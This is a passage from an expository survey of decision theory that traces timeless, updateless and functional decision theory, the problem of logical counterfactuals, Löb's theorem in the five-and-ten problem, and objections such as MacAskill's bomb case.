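So the agent refuses to pay because it first discards the possibility in which its willingness to pay would have earned it money. The error doesn't come from intervening on the computation.

TDT fails the test that Yudkowsky set for CDT in the counterfactual mugging. A TDT agent that expected such an offer would rewrite itself to pay, so it is reflectively inconsistent. The rewritten agent would pay only if it learned the coin's result after the rewrite. That cutoff is as arbitrary as the 7 a.m. one that Yudkowsky found in self-modifying CDT agents.

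Yudkowsky's 2010 paper restricts decision-determined problems to those that refer only to decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. This excludes the counterfactual mugging, because nobody asks for the $100 if the coin lands tails. He could have set the mugging aside for that reason, but the restriction also excludes his best real-life example, the hitchhiker, who never faces the decision to pay in town if the driver leaves him in the desert. Yudkowsky didn't set the mugging aside. He wrote in 2009 that paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, and that he had no general theory that gave it.

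Even people who one-box may be reluctant to pay. In Newcomb's problem the million might be in the box, but here you know the coin landed heads and no reward is coming. One can agree that paying is the best policy and still deny that it is the right act, as causal decision theorists do about one-boxing. The value of the policy also depends on which predictors you thought you might meet. If you had thought you were just as likely to meet one who takes $10,000 on tails from anyone who would have paid on heads, being a payer would have had no advantage.

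### Deciding without updating

Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the same forum, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon and wrote up an alternative. His proposal, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT).

Wei Dai treats the agent as a program, *S*, that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The world is a larger program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. Since the agent doesn't know which program the world is, it starts with a list of candidates, a probability for each, and a measure of how much it values each way they might run. When it receives an input, it works out what would happen across all the candidates if *S* responded to that input with each possible output, and it returns the output with the highest expected value. If a candidate contains a different program that always gives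 the same output as *S*, the calculation includes the effects of that program's output too, so UDT keeps TDT's reason for cooperating with a copy.

The probabilities of the candidates never change. An observation tells the agent which input it is choosing for, but it doesn't remove any candidate from the sum. Wei Dai works through the mugging for an agent that starts with $100. The input is "heads", and the agent compares:

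Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing, so the agent pays. The predictor needn't be perfect, because paying is better as long as it raises the chance of getting the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

An agent like this can still learn, as Wei Dai shows with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour that comes up. Averaged over all the orders in which the balls could come out, it does best if it always states the proportion of red among the balls that remain. After one red ball, that is 4/9, the same number an ordinary updating agent would give. The two kinds of agent differ only when an act in one possibility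 affects the payoff in another, as it does when a predictor is involved.

In the 2009 version of UDT, the agent chooses an output for one input at a time. A 2010 revision has it choose a whole plan at once, with an output for every input. Both versions are incomplete. Wei Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that estimates what would follow from a given output of *S*, and he lists as open problems how to handle mathematical uncertainty and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. UDT removes the step that makes TDT refuse to pay, but it still requires a way to estimate what would follow if a computation had a different output.

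### When you can see the million

Yudkowsky thinks people should leave the $1,000 even in Gibbard and Harper's variant of Newcomb's problem, where the million is in plain view. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, he writes that any reflectively consistent theory "would necessarily pass up the thousand". He makes this claim before introducing TDT's rule, and he never applies the rule to the case.

Whether a TDT agent would leave the $1,000 depends on whether *R* includes "the box is full" as a fixed fact, which he doesn't specify. Suppose the predictor never errs, and fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. If *R* does include that fact, taking everything is worth $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000, so the agent would take everything if it ever found the box full.

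Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals gives the opposite answer. It uses the evidence to revise beliefs about the variables at the top of the graph, then makes the intervention and recomputes everything downstream, including what the agent has already seen. The contents of the box are downstream of the agent's computation. If that computation had output "take the $1,000", the box would have been empty and the agent would have had only the $1,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, although it has to reason that the box it sees is full would have been empty.

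Yudkowsky probably had something like the second reading in mind. In 2009 he counted the hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, and a hitchhiker who has reached town is in the same position, because paying is a pure loss if the rescue is a fixed fact. But Pearl's procedure can't help with the mugging, because the agent's computation doesn't influence the coin, which still lands heads after the intervention.

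A UDT agent doesn't face this choice of readings, because it never treats the contents of the box as fixed. But UDT gives strange advice in a harsher version of the problem, due to Gary Drescher. The predictor fills the box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 whether the box looks full or empty, and it errs 1% of the time. Always leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,000 on average, while leaving it only when the box is full is worth $10,990. A UDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it finds the box empty, and gets nothing.

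### Other agents who are also predicting

In 2009, Yudkowsky listed the counterfactual mugging as one of three problems that TDT could not solve. The other two involve agents who respond to one another.

In one problem, from the economist Robin Hanson, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them form a coalition and agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four left out an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six members of the new coalition are better off. Now two of the agents with an eighth have a reason to join the four who get nothing and split the pie six ways again. Whatever a majority agrees on, some other majority can do better. Yudkowsky wanted to know what ideal agents would do, and had no answer. The symmetry that settles the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help, since the agents are all alike and nothing about them determines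 which six should form the coalition.

The last problem is an infinite regress in the prisoner's dilemma. A TDT agent wants to cooperate only if its opponent would match its choice, whether that is to cooperate or defect. Predicting that the opponent will cooperate isn't enough, since the agent could then defect and collect 5. The opponent reasons the same way, so each agent's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own. Two similar agents can avoid the regress by assuming that they will reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had no general method for agents with different options and different stakes.

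He described the limit precisely. TDT works when the other agents' choices depend only on your own choice, either because the problem says so, as with Newcomb's predictor, or because of symmetry. The players don't have to be alike in the first case. In a game that he takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, Row moves first and Column second:

| Payoffs (Row, Column) | Column holds back | Column presses |
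|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row protects itself | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Pressing is better for Column whatever Row has done. Row expects this and protects itself, so each gets 2. But if Row can reliably predict Column, a TDT agent playing Column would hold back, reasoning that it gets 3 by holding back and 2 by pressing. The difficulty begins when Column also tries to predict how Row will respond to its predictions.

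Altair describes two partial solutions that computer scientists had found for programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz presented a program that cooperates only with exact duplicates of itself. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev presented one that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Given enough time to search for proofs, two programs of Slepnev's kind cooperate even if their code differs. But his program also cooperates with opponents who would cooperate whatever it does, where a TDT agent would defect and earn more.

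The problem returns when the players can't see each other's code. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined two people who each design an AI and receive whatever it earns. The AIs face puzzles like Newcomb's problem and the mugging, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other with their code hidden. The commenter thought it rational for two humans to defect in a single round. If so, each designer should also build an AI that defects, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise timeless or updateless algorithm. The commenter disliked such exceptions and suggested instead that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted it to do. An AI following this rule would pay the mugger and defect against the other AI. Someone who believes the two designers think alike could reply that they should cooperate too, but that again requires judging how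 alike two reasoners have to be.

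## The missing account of logical counterfactuals, 2010 to 2026

TDT and UDT both require an agent to compare what would happen if its own computation had different outputs. A deterministic computation has only one possible output, so every other output the agent considers is logically impossible. A claim about what would follow from one of these impossible outputs is a logical counterfactual. Neither theory included a method for determining which logical counterfactuals are correct.

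Ordinary counterfactuals don't raise this problem. There is a possible history in which Oswald missed Kennedy, but none in which 678 × 987 equals 669,168. The true product is 669,186, so anyone who also accepts the false one can subtract and get 0 = 18. From there they can prove that any two numbers are equal, including any two payoffs. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion. An agent that had proved it would one-box could therefore prove that two-boxing would earn it a billion dollars, and also that it would earn nothing.

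In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky answers that an agent that is still deciding doesn't know which of its outputs are impossible. Before anyone proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. An agent can reason the same way about an output it won't produce, as long as it admits even a tiny chance that further thought will change its mind.

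Because a TDT agent doesn't yet know its output, it can coherently suppose that it two-boxes. But not knowing the output doesn't determine what else should change under that supposition. The prediction has to change, while the agent's genes have to stay the same.

### Four arguments from 2010

Observation can't directly settle whether EDT, CDT or TDT is right, because they disagree about the consequences of decisions an agent doesn't make, and the agent sees only the consequences of the decision it makes. Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky gives four arguments for imagining the output of the agent's decision computation changing everywhere at once.

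Yudkowsky argues that a TDT agent can test its predictions by doing something different "just once for curiosity". If it normally one-boxes but two-boxes once, it finds the box empty, as it expected. In the gum problem, an EDT agent without the gene would find its prediction wrong. If it chewed gum for a few months, it would get abscesses at the low rate of other people without the gene, not at the high rate it had used to rule out chewing. This is a good argument against EDT without the tickle defence. It is weaker against CDT because, as Yudkowsky himself points out, a causal decision theorist who normally two-boxes can propose a different test, in which some force the predictor didn't foresee presses the button for one box. The box will be empty, as CDT predicts. Each test makes the kind of change that agents imagine under one of the theories, so neither test shows which kind they should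 imagine when choosing.

TDT also avoids the visible contradiction of imagining that Andy and his exact copy choose differently. But this argument covers only exact copies and perfect predictors. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, one-boxing and finding an empty box is unlikely but not contradictory.

Yudkowsky's third argument is that a TDT agent uses the same graph for itself as for anyone else in its situation, while a CDT agent treats itself as an exception. A causal decision theorist can answer that they would give other players the same advice they give themselves. They use one method to predict choices and another to recommend them, whoever is choosing. TDT makes a similar distinction, because it cuts the arrows leading into the agent's output only when the agent is deciding.

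The remaining argument is that TDT agents win. Yudkowsky writes that since nobody can observe a counterfactual, one should pick a rule for counterfactuals that leads to rewarding outcomes. This argument matters most, but anyone who sides with Rachel against Irene will reject it. Even someone who accepts it still needs to know, in an unfamiliar situation, what else would change along with the agent's output.

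The paper gives no general rule for working out logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky acknowledges the gaps. He says "ask a human mathematician" will do for now as a way to find the probability that an unfinished computation will have a given output. He draws what he calls a "somewhat ad-hoc" arrow from Andy's computation to an imperfect prediction, because altering the computation would alter the prediction but altering the prediction wouldn't alter Andy.

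He also suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, knowing A usually leaves some doubt about D, which learning C would reduce. But if A *logically implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, knowing A is enough to establish D. He adds that someone will have to find a better method if his arrow ever leads an agent to take seriously a world it could know to be inconsistent.

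### Repair by graph and repair by proof

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) examined two possible accounts of logical counterfactuals. They were trying to make UDT precise, but TDT needs such an account too.

One way to evaluate logical counterfactuals is to extend Yudkowsky's graphs. The agent would have a graph of physical and logical connections, change the node for its own algorithm, and recompute everything that depends on it. But to draw this graph from a detailed physical description of the world, the agent would have to work out which parts of the world run its algorithm. That could be hard, because its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma might run the same algorithm in another programming language or in a deliberately scrambled form.

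Even a perfect detector of copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating becomes worthwhile at 71%, but the agent will conclude that it should cooperate only if its graph has an arrow of the right strength from its algorithm to the opponent's act. Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for drawing such arrows, especially to opponents who rely on a rough model of the agent and never refer to its algorithm.

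The other way replaces the graph with a program that represents the world. This program computes an outcome and contains the agent's program somewhere inside it. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove, for some policy, that the outcome follows if the agent's program outputs that policy. It adopts the first policy with such a proof. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent finds no proof that either choice yields $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and one-boxes. The proof covers how the predictor uses the agent's program, so nobody has to locate the copies in advance.

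No real computer could run this procedure, because it has to determine whether a proof exists anywhere in an endless list. Soares and Fallenstein accept that, since they wanted a definition of a good decision rather than a practical program. A worse problem is that the procedure requires certainty about outcomes, so it doesn't cover situations that involve chance.

It can also make skill at prediction a handicap. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the other player, the agent, is a powerful predictor writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

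### Five dollars or ten

The principle of explosion makes proof search dangerous even in trivial choices. In the "five-and-ten" problem, an agent can take $5 or $10. Suppose its program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The danger comes from the statement *S*: "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing."

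1. Suppose *S* has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The program then takes the $5.
3. The first half of *S* is true, because taking the $5 pays $5. The second half is also true in classical logic, where an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" clause is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if *S* has such a proof, *S* is true.

The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, any such system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. If the program searches long enough, it therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the $5. The proof is valid, but the program rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because of that rejection.

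The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein studied avoids this problem when an agent applies it to itself. It starts with the best outcome, so it first looks for a proof that one of the acts yields $10. Suppose the axioms proved that the agent never takes the $5. By explosion, they would also prove that taking the $5 yields $10. The agent could then take the $5 because of that proof, which would contradict the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, this can't happen, and the agent takes the $10.

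The protection disappears when someone uses the procedure to judge a different program. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low" in a setting where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The axioms prove that it never outputs "Medium", so they also prove that outputting "Medium" would be worth 3, and the procedure may pick Medium as the program's best option. The procedure therefore gets the right answer about itself through self-reference, without a correct account of what would have happened otherwise.

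Conditional probabilities don't obviously help, because they are undefined for an act the agent is certain to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the agent is only almost certain. It can take $1 or $100, but a cosmic ray very occasionally makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, after which it needs a $1,000 medical check. If it expects to take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has struck, which would leave it $900 worse off after the check. So under EDT it takes the $1, as it expected to.

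### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a successor to TDT. As in TDT, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure. In the notation used earlier, the formula is:

FDT: U(*A*) = Σ P(*O* | *do*(*F*(*x*) = *A*)) × V(*O*)

*F*(*x*) is the output of the agent's decision function when it observes *x*. FDT differs from TDT mainly in how the agent uses what it observes. A TDT agent weighs its outputs given everything it knows about the rest of the universe, whereas an FDT agent uses its observation only to pick out which output to vary, and still considers the possibilities that the observation rules out. Like a UDT agent, it would therefore pay in the counterfactual mugging and leave the $1,000 even when it can see the million.

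FDT also gives attractive answers in some newer problems. In one, a predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't pay. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying then means that the house has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help, since an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own mind perfectly. An FDT agent refuses, because its output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

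CDT does badly in a problem based on an old story about Death. An agent is in Damascus and can flee to Aleppo for $1,000, but Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. A CDT agent who expects to stay has a reason to flee, and one who expects to flee has a reason to stay. A CDT agent would also refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave it a 50% chance of escaping, because it evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of its choice. An FDT agent without the coin stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in a leading philosophy journal, defended FDT with counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

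FDT doesn't solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would update the agent's beliefs as if any given logical sentence were true, but they didn't know how to define one, so FDT takes a finished graph of dependencies as an input. They call learning such a graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

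To get around this, they also considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible, instead of what would happen if its actual function had a different output. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the actual function, so to get the right answer, the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently.

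Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals as technical rather than philosophical, because people often notice when others are predicting them and reason sensibly about it. This shows that people have useful rules of thumb, but not that there is always a correct answer for those rules to approximate.

### The bomb

The best-known objection to FDT is a thought experiment in MacAskill's *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which you can see, and taking that box will kill you painfully. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

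FDT recommends the left box. An agent disposed to take it has a one in a trillion trillion chance of finding a bomb there and dying, while an agent disposed to take the right box almost always pays $100. On average, taking the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong. He argues that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one, and here the options are losing $100 and burning to death.

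Defenders reply that one should judge a way of deciding by how it does across all the cases the predictor might produce, and that an FDT agent will almost never face the case MacAskill describes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, one such defence, stresses that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. Some defenders add that if the predictor works by simulation, an agent who sees a bomb may be the simulated one, whose choice of the left box keeps the real agent safe. But this possibility gives the agent a reason to take the left box only if it also cares about the real agent.

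The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal that rejected it, similarly objects to FDT's advice on blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can run a program that will cost you and her $1,000,000 each unless you pay her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that you will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs you $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even after the program has started. Schwarz replies that someone already facing blackmail can't choose not to be blackmailed. To get agents that do well among predictors, he suggests giving them different desires, such as a concern for others or for their own integrity, and leaving CDT unchanged.

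These objections apply more to FDT's refusal to discard possibilities, which it shares with UDT, than to its reliance on logical counterfactuals. TDT's advice about the bomb depends on the same ambiguity as its advice about the visible million. If the agent treats what it sees as fixed, it takes the right box and lives. The bomb case is harder to accept than the hitchhiker's because the hitchhiker who pays in town has already benefited from being willing to pay, while the person looking at the bomb has gained nothing from being willing to take the left box.

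### When two processes run the same computation

MacAskill's other main objection uses TDT's calculator example. Suppose a foreign calculator works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign in front of every positive answer and none in front of negative answers. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it marks positive numbers. Nothing inside the machine determines which reading is right. So if the best choice depends on whether a predictor runs your computation, it may also depend on how someone chooses to read the predictor's symbols.

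A defender of TDT can answer that the agent needs only dependence between the calculators, not sameness. Both displays depend on the value of 678 × 987 however we read the minus sign, so the graph can have one computation node with an arrow to each display. This handles the foreign calculator but sets no limit on such translations. With a contrived enough code, one could read almost any computation into almost any object.

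MacAskill also imagines changing a predictor in small steps, from one that looks only at some trait that happens to be common among one-boxers to one that runs the agent's own algorithm. FDT recommends two boxes at the start and one box at the end, so at some point a trivial change in the predictor reverses the advice. That isn't absurd in itself, because the expected values change smoothly. If the prediction follows your output with probability *r* and is otherwise unrelated to it, one-boxing is better when *r* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when *r* is above 0.1%. But this reply assumes that *r* has a definite value at every step, which MacAskill doubts.

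Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT is no better off than FDT, because a deterministic agent can't perform any act except the one it does perform. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that CDT doesn't hold the initial state of the world fixed. If the universe had started out slightly differently, the agent could have acted differently without breaking any law of logic. The two theories do differ here, because CDT requires imagining a false history, while FDT requires imagining that a false piece of mathematics is true.

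### Learning what depends on what

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare what you need to know to apply each theory and how you could learn it from evidence. For EDT, you can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. For CDT, you can run an experiment that randomly assigns their acts. FDT requires you to know what would happen if every instance of the agent's program gave a different output, and they see no way to learn this from observation and experiment, even in principle. They call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and think that solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causation.

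They also split FDT into two parts, its refusal to update on observations and its logical notion of causation, and check what each part contributes. "Updateless" versions of CDT and EDT evaluate the agent's whole rule for responding to observations, without first conditioning on what it has seen:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin |
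|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT wins the million in Newcomb's problem using only ordinary physical causation, because the predictor has examined the agent's rule, which makes the rule a cause of the prediction. On this analysis, a one-boxer needs logical counterfactuals only if there is a twin. But Soares and Fallenstein had already found that this approach fails when the predictor works from an older copy of the agent's program. The agent's present rule then has no physical effect on the prediction, so updateless CDT treats the two as unrelated.

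MacDermott and colleagues consider updateless EDT "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT. An agent can learn what it needs from observation alone, and they expect updateless EDT to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers already regard as poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, agents could do without a theory of logical counterfactuals for most purposes. The older problem with conditional probabilities would remain, since they are undefined for any rule that an agent is certain it doesn't follow.
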